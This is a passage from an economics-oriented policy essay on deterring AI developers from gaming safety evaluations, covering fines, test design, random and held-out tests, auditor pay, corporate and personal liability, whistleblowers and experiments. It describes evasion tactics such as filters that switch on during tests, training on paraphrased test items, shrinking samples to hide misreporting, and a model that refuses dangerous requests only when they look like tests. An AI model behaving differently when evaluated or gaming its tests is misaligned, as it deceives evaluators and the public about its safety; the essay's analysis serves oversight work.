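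A regulator can also act on concealment directly. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, compare measures taken in advance, such as a tax on avoidance, with punishing it afterwards, and find that advance measures, where feasible, reduce the incentive for avoidance. A regulator cannot tax the shredding of test logs, but it could make concealment more expensive by requiring developers to keep complete training and test records. If this quadrupled the cost of halving *d* to $80 million, the fine needed to deter Larkfield would fall from about $3 billion to about $1.2 billion.

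Tabbach's *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* gives a reason to tolerate some avoidance. Avoidance burdens offenders, so it can replace punishments that burden society more, such as prison. This reasoning seems to fit AI companies poorly, because fines already place little burden on society, and hiding a gamed evaluation also deprives everyone else of information about a possibly dangerous model.

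Cheating may reduce spending on real improvements too. Guo, Parlane and Ryan, in *Regulatory compliance in the automobile industry*, model two carmakers facing a new emissions target. Each decides whether to install a defeat device and then how much to invest in cleaner technology. Once it knows whether the research succeeded, it decides whether to remove the device. A carmaker caught with the device pays both a fine and the cost of complying. With a 20 per cent chance of detection and a $1 billion fine, for example, keeping the device pays if compliance would cost more than $250 million. If a carmaker whose research failed would also lose $100 million of business by complying openly, the threshold drops to $150 million.

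In the model, the carmakers that install devices are typically those with little confidence in their own research, and a device that is very hard to detect removes most of the reason to invest in research. Competition encourages both research and cheating, and it can lead both companies to cheat even when both would be better off honest. A larger fine always discourages cheating, but better detection may not when competition is strong and one company is much more likely than its rival to innovate. An AI developer faces much the same choice between safety research that might fail and a trick that will probably work.

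### Announced and unpredictable tests

An evaluator with limited resources must decide how much to reveal about what it will test. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) analyzes this problem using the example of speeding drivers. Police can watch only some roads. If they announce which ones, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep the locations secret, drivers face the same small risk of being caught on every road, so they slow down everywhere if that risk is enough to deter them and nowhere if it isn't.

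In the AI case, suppose an evaluator can test two of ten dangerous areas, and making Wren safe costs Larkfield $20 million per area. If the evaluator keeps its choice secret and failing a tested area costs $150 million, leaving an area unsafe carries an expected loss of $30 million, so Larkfield makes the model safe in all ten. If failing costs only $60 million, the expected loss is $12 million, so Larkfield does nothing in any area. The evaluator would then do better to announce the two areas, because Larkfield would make those safe.

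Lazear's general result is that incentives should be concentrated on people who find the desired action hard. For students who find learning hard, that means announcing exactly what the test requires. Announcing a test's requirements is therefore a fallback for a regulator with few inspectors or small penalties.

Lazear's argument for announcing tests assumes that people who prepare for a test do what the tester wants, just as a driver who sees a police car slows down. But if an evaluator announces a list of 500 requests, Larkfield can pass by training on paraphrases of them, without making Wren any safer. The argument therefore supports announcing the areas to be tested, such as help with pathogens, much more strongly than it supports announcing the individual requests.

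### A pass mark that allows for cheating

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask how to design a test when its subject can secretly alter what goes into it. Their leading example is a car with a defeat device. The tester commits to a rule and wants to approve only products whose true quality reaches some baseline. The maker knows the rule, wants approval whatever the true quality, and can fake a different quality at a cost that rises with the gap between the two. Perez-Richet and Skreta also assume that exaggerating to the top of the scale is relatively costly, and that one big exaggeration costs no more than reaching the same level in two steps.

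Perez-Richet and Skreta's solution is to set the pass mark above the real baseline and let developers of good products cheat to reach it. Suppose a regulator wants models to refuse at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests in ordinary use, and approval is worth just enough to a developer to justify faking three percentage points. The regulator sets the pass mark at 98. A developer whose model really refuses 96 per cent fakes two points and passes. One whose model refuses 94 per cent would have to fake four, which would cost more than approval is worth. The regulator therefore approves every model that meets the baseline and rejects the rest, although some developers of good models cheat to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best tests in their setting must rely on it.

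How well this works depends on how expensive faking is. In one of the paper's worked examples, true quality is spread evenly between −3 and 2, the baseline is 0 and approval is worth 1 to the maker. Faking a difference of *x* costs γ*x*/(1 + *x*), where γ scales the cost.

- With γ = 2, a pass mark of 1 sorts every product correctly.
- With γ = 1.3, even a pass mark at the very top of the scale is too low. The tester has to approve some bad products at random, including about 13 per cent of those just under the baseline, because their makers would otherwise fake their way to certain approval.
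- With γ = 1, the tester must also turn away a fifth of the good products.
- With γ = 0, the test is worthless, since anyone can produce any result.

Perez-Richet and Skreta count expected fines and damage to reputation among the costs of faking. A larger expected penalty therefore makes the test more informative, as well as deterring some developers from gaming it.

I would be wary of raising a safety threshold on this basis alone.

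The model assumes that a bigger lie costs more. This is plausible for a developer that trains on copies of the test, but much less so for one that uses a defeat device. Once Larkfield has built a filter that switches on during tests, raising the score from 70 to 98 may cost no more than raising it from 94 to 98. The tester must also know how much faking costs. And a regulator that fines developers for gaming can hardly publish a pass mark that good developers can reach only by gaming the test.

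A tester can also improve the test by detecting falsification. If it can observe how much a maker has falsified, it can mark results down accordingly, which makes faking partly self-defeating. This requires more grades than pass and fail. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking costs little, and that when faking costs nothing, detection is the only way to get useful information from the test. For AI, the gap between a model's scores on public and held-out items could serve as a measure of falsification.

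### Random tests for AI developers

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), model a developer that knows of relevant tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score, the developer trains its model, and then the evaluator draws the tasks. The paper proves that an evaluator that publishes a fixed list leaving out some relevant tasks cannot guarantee the best model for society, because the developer has no reason to work on anything off the list.

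If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private collection, the developer's best response is to do well on average across the tasks it believes the evaluator might draw. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it will train for tasks that the evaluator doesn't have. The shortfall from the social optimum is at most four times the largest possible difference in score, multiplied by the distance between the developer's beliefs and the true importance of the tasks. A well-informed developer that thinks the evaluator is equally well informed would therefore train for the right things.

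However, a score from a single task is very noisy. Averaging over *k* tasks divides the variance by roughly *k*, but also shows the developer *k* tasks each round. In a repeated test, the upper limit on the shortfall grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *N*), where *m* is the number of tasks shown so far and *N* is the number of relevant tasks. If *N* is 400, the limit reaches half of its worst-case value after 100 rounds when the evaluator reveals 4 tasks a round, and after about 13 rounds when it reveals 32.

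The evaluator can counter this by finding gaps in its collection and filling them. Truong and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for the best number of tasks per round, which rises with the noise in the scores and with the correction rate. With 400 relevant tasks, pass-or-fail scoring and a correction rate of 10 per cent a round, the formula gives three or four tasks, which is too few to base a release decision on. The formula gives equal weight to noise and to the developer's narrow training, whereas a regulator deciding on one model would probably care more about noise.

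Truong and colleagues tried the scheme on data from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, and the simulated evaluator knew of tasks covering only four. Without correction, the shortfall kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, it peaked and then fell. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default. HELM, a well-known public collection of tests, for example, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

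In this model, the developer really improves at whatever it trains for. It can neglect untested dangers, but it cannot submit a different version for testing or install a defeat device. Random selection therefore solves only part of the gaming problem. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

Even a well-designed test depends on careful auditors. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, model a government that cannot tell good auditors from bad ones and has to choose how to pay them. In the model, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies gradually copy whichever strategies are doing well. A good auditor detects unsafe development 60 per cent of the time but loses 1 unit without public money. A bad auditor detects nothing and breaks even. Companies see which kind they face before deciding how safe to be.

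A government bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company that an auditor catches would not sustain good auditing. As in the inspection game, successful deterrence removes the reward for inspecting. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1 unit, while poor auditors break even. In the long run no auditor invests in quality, and the companies go back to behaving as if there were no audits.

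Alternatively, the government could pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back if it discovers unsafe conduct that the auditor missed. A good auditor whose companies behave safely now earns 0.2 units, while a poor auditor loses its payment and earns nothing. Bova et al. find that this scheme sustains good auditing, though not everywhere or all the time, because auditors sometimes grow complacent once companies are reliably safe. Adding bounties weakens the scheme. Very high payments also lead auditors to keep slowing companies down even where the risks are too low to justify it.

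The scheme needs a government that can find out what auditors missed, by monitoring incidents or repeating some audits itself. If it rarely discovers a miss, poor auditors keep their payments and good ones lose their advantage. The benefits were also weaker when Bova et al. reduced the number of AI companies to ten, which is closer to the number at the frontier. A field trial in India has tested changes to auditors' incentives on real firms.

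### Three simulations from 2026

Researchers have also used simulations to study situations too complicated to solve on paper. The researchers choose the costs, the penalties and the available ways of cheating, so a simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce an effect. They can also find out which assumption is responsible by changing one at a time. But the results cannot show how common gaming is, or how large a fine would change a real developer's behavior.

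*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals. The firms have seven possible strategies, ranging from exceeding the legal standard to openly breaking it. The paper tests five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of 240 periods for each, and measures how many firms end up just inside the legal limit.

| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm (index) |
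|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rule | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise, fixed rule | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rule, adjusted as harm or clustering rises | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Regulator that learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 0.183 |
| Adjusted rule with randomised audits and outcome reviews | 38.0% | 0.177 |

The last of these used no more audits than its budget already allowed. Most of its reduction in harm came from outcome reviews, which are triggered by signs of actual harm. The harm index was 0.197 when the reviews were removed and 0.179 when the randomisation was removed. Raising the chance of an audit from 12 to 16 per cent, without reviews or randomisation, left the index at 0.196. Larger penalties reduced open violations under the precise rule but did not stop firms from clustering near the limit.

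The full package still did no better on harm than the vague rule, so it mostly undid the damage caused by making the rule precise. Outcome reviews also depend on harm becoming visible reasonably soon. That may happen when a model gives bad medical advice, but if a model could help someone make a pathogen, the harm may not be visible until it is too late to act.

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a safety or compliance figure twice a year for six years. They tested five ways of misreporting against five audit policies, running each combination 30 times. An auditor flags a report that differs from the true figure by more than sampling error would explain. For a figure near 50 per cent, that margin is about 3 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 and about 10 points with a sample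 of 100.

A company that always exaggerated by 5 points failed its first audit. One that also cut its sample to 100 escaped detection under four of the five policies, because the exaggeration then fell within the margin of error. One of those four stepped up audits after a suspicious result. Only the policy that required a minimum sample size caught the company, and that rule would also flag honest companies with little data. An AI developer could use the same tactic by reporting a dangerous-capability test with very few attempts.

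The simulation also supports a regulator announcing the audit rate but keeping the dates secret. A company that knew the audit dates reported honestly on those dates and exaggerated on all the others, and none of the five policies caught it. When the auditor drew four of the twelve dates at random and kept them private, the company was caught in every run, after an average of 1.3 rounds if it always exaggerated and 2.1 if it tried to guess the dates. The simulation contains no fines or profits, so it shows which tricks an audit policy would expose but not whether a company would try them.

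Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a larger simulation with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. One version used language models to make the strategic decisions, and another used fixed rules. Over 40 simulated months, the developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product work while the evaluator published scores on up to 13 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues then compared each score with how well the developer's model served the customers whose needs most resembled that benchmark.

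When language models made the decisions, replacing public tests with held-out ones narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. In all ten runs, it widened the gap on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It narrowed the gap on nine benchmarks when fixed rules made the decisions.

This happened because the public and held-out versions measured different things. The clinical benchmark mainly tested knowledge, but its held-out version gave more credit for reasoning, which the developers were better at. Their scores rose even though their models served clinical customers no better. When Dave and colleagues gave the held-out tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

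With fixed rules, 93 to 96 per cent of the change in the gap came from the scoring alone, and 11 of the 13 benchmarks had no detectable effect on what the models could do. The held-out tests narrowed most gaps by measuring different things, with little sign that they led developers to build better models. However, the simulated developers were not instructed to target the held-out tests, and the outcome was customer satisfaction rather than safety. When Dave and colleagues counted only the customers who cared most about safety, the effect of four of the 13 benchmarks reversed, either from narrowing the gap to widening it or from widening to narrowing.

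## Theory of punishing companies, individuals or both

The theory so far treats Larkfield as a single decision-maker, but the engineer or manager who games a test can have very different gains and losses from the company.

### When a fine on the company is enough

A company that faces a large fine has good reason to stop its staff from incurring it, and can do so by withholding bonuses until results have held up and dismissing people who cheat. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, model a company and an employee whose decisions together determine how much damage an accident does. If the company can observe the employee's conduct and adjust pay to match, a fine on either one alone gives both the right incentives. Fining only the employee works because the employee demands higher pay from a company that takes more risks. Fining both for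 the full damage would make them too cautious. Since companies are cheaper to pursue, Segerson and Tietenberg would fine only the company in this ideal case.

The result depends on pay that closely follows conduct, a fine set at the right level, and a company and employee who both have enough money to cover it. These conditions often fail. The damage may appear only after the employee has left, and it may be impossible to trace to one person. If pay doesn't respond to the decisions of either the company or the employee, each needs a separate penalty.

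A company that is liable for all the harm its employees cause may still be unable to penalise them enough to make them careful. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) give an example in which an employee's carelessness raises the chance of a $500,000 accident from 1 to 4 per cent. Taking care would cost the employee the equivalent of $2,000 and prevent $15,000 of expected harm. The most the company can do is withhold about $32,000 in pay. The extra 3 per cent chance of losing that sum costs the employee less than $1,000 on average, which is less than the cost of taking care. If the state can take a further $100,000 after an accident, carelessness costs the employee about $4,000 on average, so the employee takes care.

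The company also benefits, because its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 or less, even though it must pay higher wages to compensate employees for the risk of a fine. A developer that wants honest tests might therefore welcome some personal sanctions on its staff.

Raising the company's fine has a limited effect, because the company is already using pay and dismissal as far as it can. It might respond by monitoring staff more closely, or by paying them above the market rate so that they have more to lose if dismissed. But Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that high pay does not deter people who expect to lose their jobs unless they cheat. This applies to a manager whose project will close if the launch is delayed.

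Some companies cannot pay for the harm they might cause, so liability gives them little incentive to pass on to their staff. When a company can pay, the money comes from shareholders, who seldom know how staff ran a particular test. Arlen and Kraakman observe that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the burden of policing their staff but do not directly bear the company's liability. They cite research in which such companies were more likely to commit crimes when managers owned a smaller stake. In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) likewise thinks civil liability and pay arrangements have a limited effect on managers.

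### A manager with a bonus at stake

Suppose Larkfield promises its head of testing a $2 million bonus if Wren launches by the summer, and she can secure it by approving a weak test. There is a 20 per cent chance that the gaming is discovered, and a 50 per cent chance that investigators then trace it to her. Her chance of punishment, *s*, is therefore 0.1. If she is punished, Larkfield takes back the bonus and dismisses her, and she loses $1 million in pay before she finds another job. Her expected loss is $300,000, which is less than the bonus, so she approves the test. Tripling Larkfield's fine would not affect her incentives unless it led Larkfield to treat her differently.

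To deter her, the loss would have to exceed $20 million, which is more than most managers own. A five-year ban from the industry might cost her $15 million in pay. Together with the lost bonus, that gives an expected loss of $1.7 million, which is still too little. Adding a personal fine of $4 million would raise the expected loss to $2.1 million, just enough to deter her.

Prison can deter people who have too little money for a fine to work. Segerson and Tietenberg derive the shortest sentence that deters. Let *b* be the benefit from misconduct, *J* the sentence's cost to the offender in money terms, and *φ* the further damage to reputation as a fraction of *J*. The sentence deters when

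*J* > *b* / (*s* × (1 + *φ*)).

With *b* = $2 million, *s* = 0.1 and *φ* = 0.5, *J* must exceed $13.3 million. If the manager would give up $10 million to avoid a year in prison, the sentence must be about 16 months. The harm does not appear in the formula, so the sentence depends on what she stood to gain and how likely she was to face punishment. If a named person had to sign each test result, so that investigators could always trace it, *s* would double and eight months would be enough.

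Long prison sentences are a poor substitute for a higher *s*. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of the stigma and brutality, and that people discount the later years. If so, doubling the sentence while halving the chance of punishment would weaken deterrence.

A company can also undo a personal fine by paying it. Polinsky and Shavell note that when a company and its employee can reallocate a fine by contract, it does not matter which of them the state fines. In their 1993 paper, they would even allow such agreements if the two penalties together equal the harm. But if a legal cap lets Larkfield profit from gaming, the company can buy the manager's cooperation by promising to cover her $4 million fine. In that case, a personal fine needs a ban on reimbursement to work. Larkfield cannot serve a prison sentence for her, but it could pay her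 more to accept the risk of one.

When an employee is also fined, Polinsky and Shavell would subtract that fine from the company's, because the company already bears it through higher wages. Arlen and Kraakman reply that this holds for accidents but not for deliberate wrongs, since a company has no reason to compensate staff for risking punishment over something it does not want them to do. Their reasoning seems to fit gaming safety evaluations better, at least where the company's own fine is large enough to make it want honest tests.

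### Punishing false results or punishing fault

Under strict liability, a developer pays whenever its evaluation result turns out to be false. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if someone intended the false result or was negligent, meaning they took less care than the law requires.

Polinsky and Shavell recommend strict liability for companies and negligence for employees. When the penalty an employee can face is limited, a negligence rule induces more care than strict liability, because the employee can avoid the penalty entirely by meeting the standard of care.

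| Checks | Cost to the manager | Chance of a false result | Total cost under strict liability | Total cost if the law requires thorough checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Basic | $20,000 | 20% | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Thorough | $100,000 | 15% | $250,000 | $100,000 |

The person who chooses the safety checks will choose basic ones under strict liability but thorough ones under a negligence rule. Under the negligence rule, nobody goes to prison if courts make no mistakes. The company should still pay for any false result, so that it takes into account the full cost of selling a model it cannot test well.

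Strict liability also requires less information. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state needs to know only the harm, whereas under a fault-based rule it must judge the conduct too. But a strict rule has a drawback for a developer. Suppose Larkfield gains $200 million by gaming, an audit exposes a false result with probability 0.2, and one honest test in five also gives a false result. The regulator can prove intent in half of the deliberate cases and never wrongly finds it in an honest one.

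| Rule | Fine must exceed | Honest developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine for any false result | $1.25 billion | $50 million |
| Fine only for proven intent | $2 billion | None |
| $200 million for any false result, a larger fine for proven intent | $1.88 billion | $8 million |

The single fine can be the smallest, but it costs honest developers the most. If half of honest tests gave false results, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, and an honest developer would expect to lose $200 million. AI tests are still unreliable enough to make this a serious objection to imposing the full fine without proof of fault. The two-part rule avoids most of this problem but needs a larger maximum fine.

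These rules lead to different results when a model has learned to recognise tests. Suppose training against Larkfield's own safety tests has taught Wren to refuse dangerous requests only when they look like test questions, without anyone intending or noticing it. A rule based on intent punishes no one. Under negligence, liability depends on whether a careful developer would have compared Wren's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, which a court may find hard to decide while methods for detecting evaluation awareness are changing quickly. Under strict liability, Larkfield pays regardless, so it has a reason to look for the problem with whatever methods it has, including ones that no regulator has thought of.

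Sending the head of testing to prison for the same result would be much harder to justify. She may have done everything anyone knew how to do, and the threat of prison would keep competent people from taking the job. Mistaken findings of negligence could also deter them, but a short list of required checks would make such mistakes less likely, because she could show that she had carried them out.

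Such a list also helps with managers who avoid learning about problems. Suppose an engineer proposes a check that would show whether Wren recognises tests. If the law punishes only those who knew that a result was false, the manager is safer refusing the check. If it showed that Wren does recognise tests, she would have to delay the launch or knowingly mislead people. Prosecutors could argue that she deliberately avoided finding out, but they would have to prove that she suspected something. If the check is compulsory, skipping it is itself the offence. Regulations sometimes do impose criminal penalties for negligence. Segerson and Tietenberg cite the US Clean Water Act, which when they wrote allowed up to a year in prison for a first negligent violation.

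### Penalties that discourage a company from looking

Even under strict liability, where a company pays whether or not it knew of misconduct, it can have a reason to stay ignorant. Investigating its own staff deters some misconduct, but it also produces evidence that makes the company more likely to pay for the rest. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) drew attention to this problem, and Arlen and Kraakman develop it.

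Suppose staff at Larkfield, an AI developer, game five evaluations a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of being exposed and drawing a $100 million fine. Larkfield expects to pay $50 million a year in fines. An internal audit team costing $5 million would cut the number of gamed evaluations to two, but its records would raise the chance of exposure for each to 60 per cent. Larkfield would then expect to pay $120 million in fines, so it does not set up the team, and larger fines would only increase the difference between the two totals.

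The problem does not affect every safeguard. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing from preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less rewarding without making exposure more likely. A developer might, for example, pay bonuses only after several years or require two people to approve a test. Strict liability is good at encouraging preventive measures because the company knows better than a court which ones will work. It is worse at making a company's promise to investigate believable, because staff know that once misconduct has happened, an investigation can only hurt the company.

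Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty that is reduced if the company has monitored its staff, investigated suspicions and reported what it found. The reduced fine should follow the standard formula, *h*/*p*. If each gamed evaluation at Larkfield does $30 million of expected harm, the fine with an audit team in place is $30 million / 0.6 = $50 million. Larkfield then expects to pay $60 million in fines for the two remaining cases, plus $5 million for the team. Without the team, it would have five cases, each with a 10 per cent chance of exposure. A fine of more than $130 million per case would then bring its expected fines above $65 million, making the team worth having.

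The remaining fine matters because a company that escaped all liability would have less reason to prevent misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman criticise both the US sentencing guidelines for companies and the state privileges for environmental audits for failing to create the right incentives. They also reject paying companies to report their own staff, since a company could encourage misconduct and then collect the reward. For gaming, the reduced fine must also exceed *g*/*p*, or senior managers could set up an audit team, game the evaluation anyway and come out ahead.

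The threat of destroying a company may also backfire. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a professional firm as a whole can discourage monitoring within it, and that civil fines may deter better under some conditions. Their example is the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, so the argument may apply more directly to firms that audit AI developers than to the developers.

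### When a developer will report itself

A regulator can go further and offer a lower fine to a company that confesses before anyone has caught it. Kaplow and Shavell analysed this choice in 1994. A company that stays silent expects to pay *p* × *F*. If a confession costs *R*, it confesses when

*R* < *p* × *F*.

In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, offenders face a $1,000 fine and a 10 per cent chance of detection, so reducing the fine to $99 for those who confess is enough to persuade them to do so. Deterrence barely changes, because the expected fine for those who stay silent is $100. The authorities save the cost of finding and proving the offence, and offenders face less risk. If the offence involved a dangerous AI model, the public would also learn of the problem sooner.

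To keep gaming unprofitable, *R* must also exceed the gain, so the full condition is

*g* < *R* < *p* × *F*.

With *g* = $200 million, *p* = 0.2 and *F* = $1.2 billion, any *R* between $200 million and $240 million would both prompt a confession and deter gaming. But leniency cannot make up for weak detection. If *p* were only 0.1, the expected fine would be $120 million, and no *R* could do both.

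The offer also has to close before the regulator announces which models it will audit. Suppose *R* is $230 million, the regulator audits half of all models, and Larkfield can still confess after learning that it faces an audit. Larkfield games the evaluation and waits. An audit exposes gaming 40 per cent of the time, so if the regulator selects Wren, the expected fine rises to $480 million, and Larkfield confesses and pays $230 million instead. If the regulator doesn't select Wren, Larkfield pays nothing. Its expected cost is therefore only $115 million, and gaming is profitable.

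Personal sanctions can discourage confession because the people who decide whether Larkfield confesses may be those who would go to prison. Confessing would save the company money, but it would raise the head of testing's chance of punishment from 10 per cent to near certainty. One solution is to give the decision to directors who had no part in the testing. Another is to offer the head of testing a lighter penalty if she reports first.

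### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose gaming that an audit would miss. If the chance of an audit exposing Larkfield is 0.2 and there is an independent chance *l* that an employee does so, then

*p* = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − *l*).

If rewards and protection raised *l* from 5 to 30 per cent, *p* would rise from 0.24 to 0.44, and the fine needed to outweigh a $200 million gain would fall from $833 million to $455 million. The chance of a report also rises with the number of people who know about the gaming. If ten employees know and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. A developer can limit how many people know, but that makes the work harder.

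An employee who cares only about money reports an offence when the reward, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, exceeds the personal cost of reporting. If the reward is a share of the fine, a larger fine produces more reports, so raising *F* also raises *p*. The reward must stay below the fine, or the company and the whistleblower could stage an offence and share the profit.

Rewards also attract false reports, which weaken deterrence if they raise *e*, the chance that an honest developer is penalised. If they raised *e* from zero to 0.05, the fine needed with *l* at 30 per cent would rise from $455 million to $513 million. Reports that investigators correctly reject do not weaken deterrence, but they take up time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, according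 to Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. An AI office would need staff who could tell a gamed evaluation from an ordinary dispute about how to test a model.

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At an AI developer, people in these positions would probably know how the company had run its tests.

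| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive, at least in part | at least 87% |
| Grudge | at least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | at least 43% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | at least 40% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The small role of money is only weak evidence against rewards, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards increase reporting, though the evidence conflicts on whether rewards weaken moral motives. They recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the SEC does (10 to 30 per cent), and perhaps a larger share in AI, where an employee may be giving up a very lucrative career. They also want a ban on retaliation, an anonymous way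 to report, enough staff to handle tips, and an advice service for employees who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also names whistleblower protection as a key means of making developers more transparent.

The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, and mostly famous ones. It includes no similar employees who stayed silent, so it cannot show how much a reward or legal protection would raise *l*. The low figure for anonymity is probably an underestimate, because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous.

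Delay may be a particular problem in AI. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. A developer may replace a model several times in that period. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, which gives a company time to correct a false result or hide the evidence.

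Between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who helped to game a test may be the best witness against the manager who ordered it, but will hesitate to come forward if that means a ban or prison. Harsher personal sanctions could therefore lower *l* unless the law offers leniency to those who report.

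## Laboratory and field experiments on inspection and punishment

Becker's theory predicts that people who dislike risk respond more to a larger fine than to an equivalent rise in the chance of punishment, and that people who like risk do the opposite. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory because they set both the chance and the size of the punishment.

### Raising the chance or raising the fine

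Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, compared the effects of certainty and severity in an experiment with 139 students at the University of Queensland. To measure their attitude to risk, each student first made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they received a profit and decided whether to comply with a regulation at a known cost or break it and risk an inspection and a fine. Friesen paid them for one lottery and one round drawn at random. They earned A$30 on average, and no fine was above A$20.

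The students followed the basic condition, *p* × *F* > *g*, fairly well. When compliance cost $5 and the fine was $20, breaking the rule saved money on average only if the chance of inspection was below 25 per cent. Compliance was 33 per cent when the chance of inspection was 20 per cent, and rose to 79 per cent when the chance was 30 per cent.

Friesen then compared rounds with the same expected fine. When breaking the rule paid on average, a larger fine usually deterred more than a higher chance of inspection. In three rounds with an expected fine of $10 and a compliance cost of $11, compliance fell from 72 to 45 to 30 per cent as inspections became more likely and fines smaller. Six of the ten such comparisons went the same way, two showed no significant change, and two went the opposite way, only one of them clearly. Overall, raising the inspection probability by one percentage point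 and reducing the fine to offset it lowered the chance of compliance by about 0.8 percentage points. When complying was cheaper on average than breaking the rule, the balance between fine size and inspection probability made little difference.

These results fit Becker's theory, since 83 per cent of the students were risk-averse in the lotteries and only 4 per cent liked risk. Students who chose more of the safe lotteries were more likely to comply.

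Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *Punishment in a Regulatory Setting*, found the same pattern in a group game. Players could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone, but each had a reason to let others contribute instead. Anderson and Stafford added a financial penalty for free riding and varied its probability and size. Contributions rose with the expected penalty, and the penalty's size had a larger effect than its probability.

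Other experiments have produced different results. Friesen cites one by Murphy and Stranlund on emissions trading, in which changing the probability while holding the expected penalty constant had no effect on compliance. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) call the experimental results on cheating mixed. In their own experiment, people reported their scores on a five-minute quiz, which is closer to a developer reporting its own test results. A higher risk of being caught reduced cheating more than a harsher punishment did, and when the experimenters checked only 1 per cent of reports, the size of the punishment made no apparent difference.

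### Students, criminals and companies

Studies of street crime mostly find that the chance of punishment deters more than its severity. Friesen describes a 1995 experiment on price fixing in which Block and Gerety compared students with prisoners. The students responded more to larger fines and the prisoners to a higher chance of detection. One explanation is that criminals like risk and students don't, but the two groups gave similar answers to hypothetical questions about risk, so it is not clear that this explains the difference.

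The kind of punishment may also matter, because a student in an experiment pays the fine within the hour, whereas a longer prison sentence adds years that an offender may barely think about. The crime studies also have problems. Researchers have to estimate the chance of punishment from past records, their estimate may differ from what offenders believe, and a rise in crime can itself change how the police and courts behave.

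Friesen argues that students are a reasonable stand-in for the people who break regulations, because many of them will become managers. That seems fair for a manager deciding about her own career. But a company with many shareholders has less reason to fear a rare loss, and a desperate start-up may behave more like the prisoners in Block and Gerety's experiment. The laboratory evidence for severe penalties therefore applies better to personal sanctions than to company fines.

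Friesen's students also knew the exact odds and could not hide a violation, appeal or go bankrupt. In theory, concealment, appeals and bankruptcy are the main things that weaken the deterrent effect of large fines, so a large fine would probably deter an AI developer less than it deterred the students.

A regulator can also punish a violation with closer scrutiny afterwards. In Harrington's 1988 model, companies that break the rules move into a group with a different inspection rate and fine, and can return to the first group by complying. This can explain why many companies comply even when inspections are rare. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which they attribute to people making imperfect decisions.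 A regulator that sets its audit rates by formula should therefore leave some margin for error.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audit

The most informative field experiment for AI evaluation took place in the heavily industrialised Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves, much as AI developers choose their outside evaluators and sometimes fund them. The written rules included safeguards: auditors had to be recertified every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

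Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

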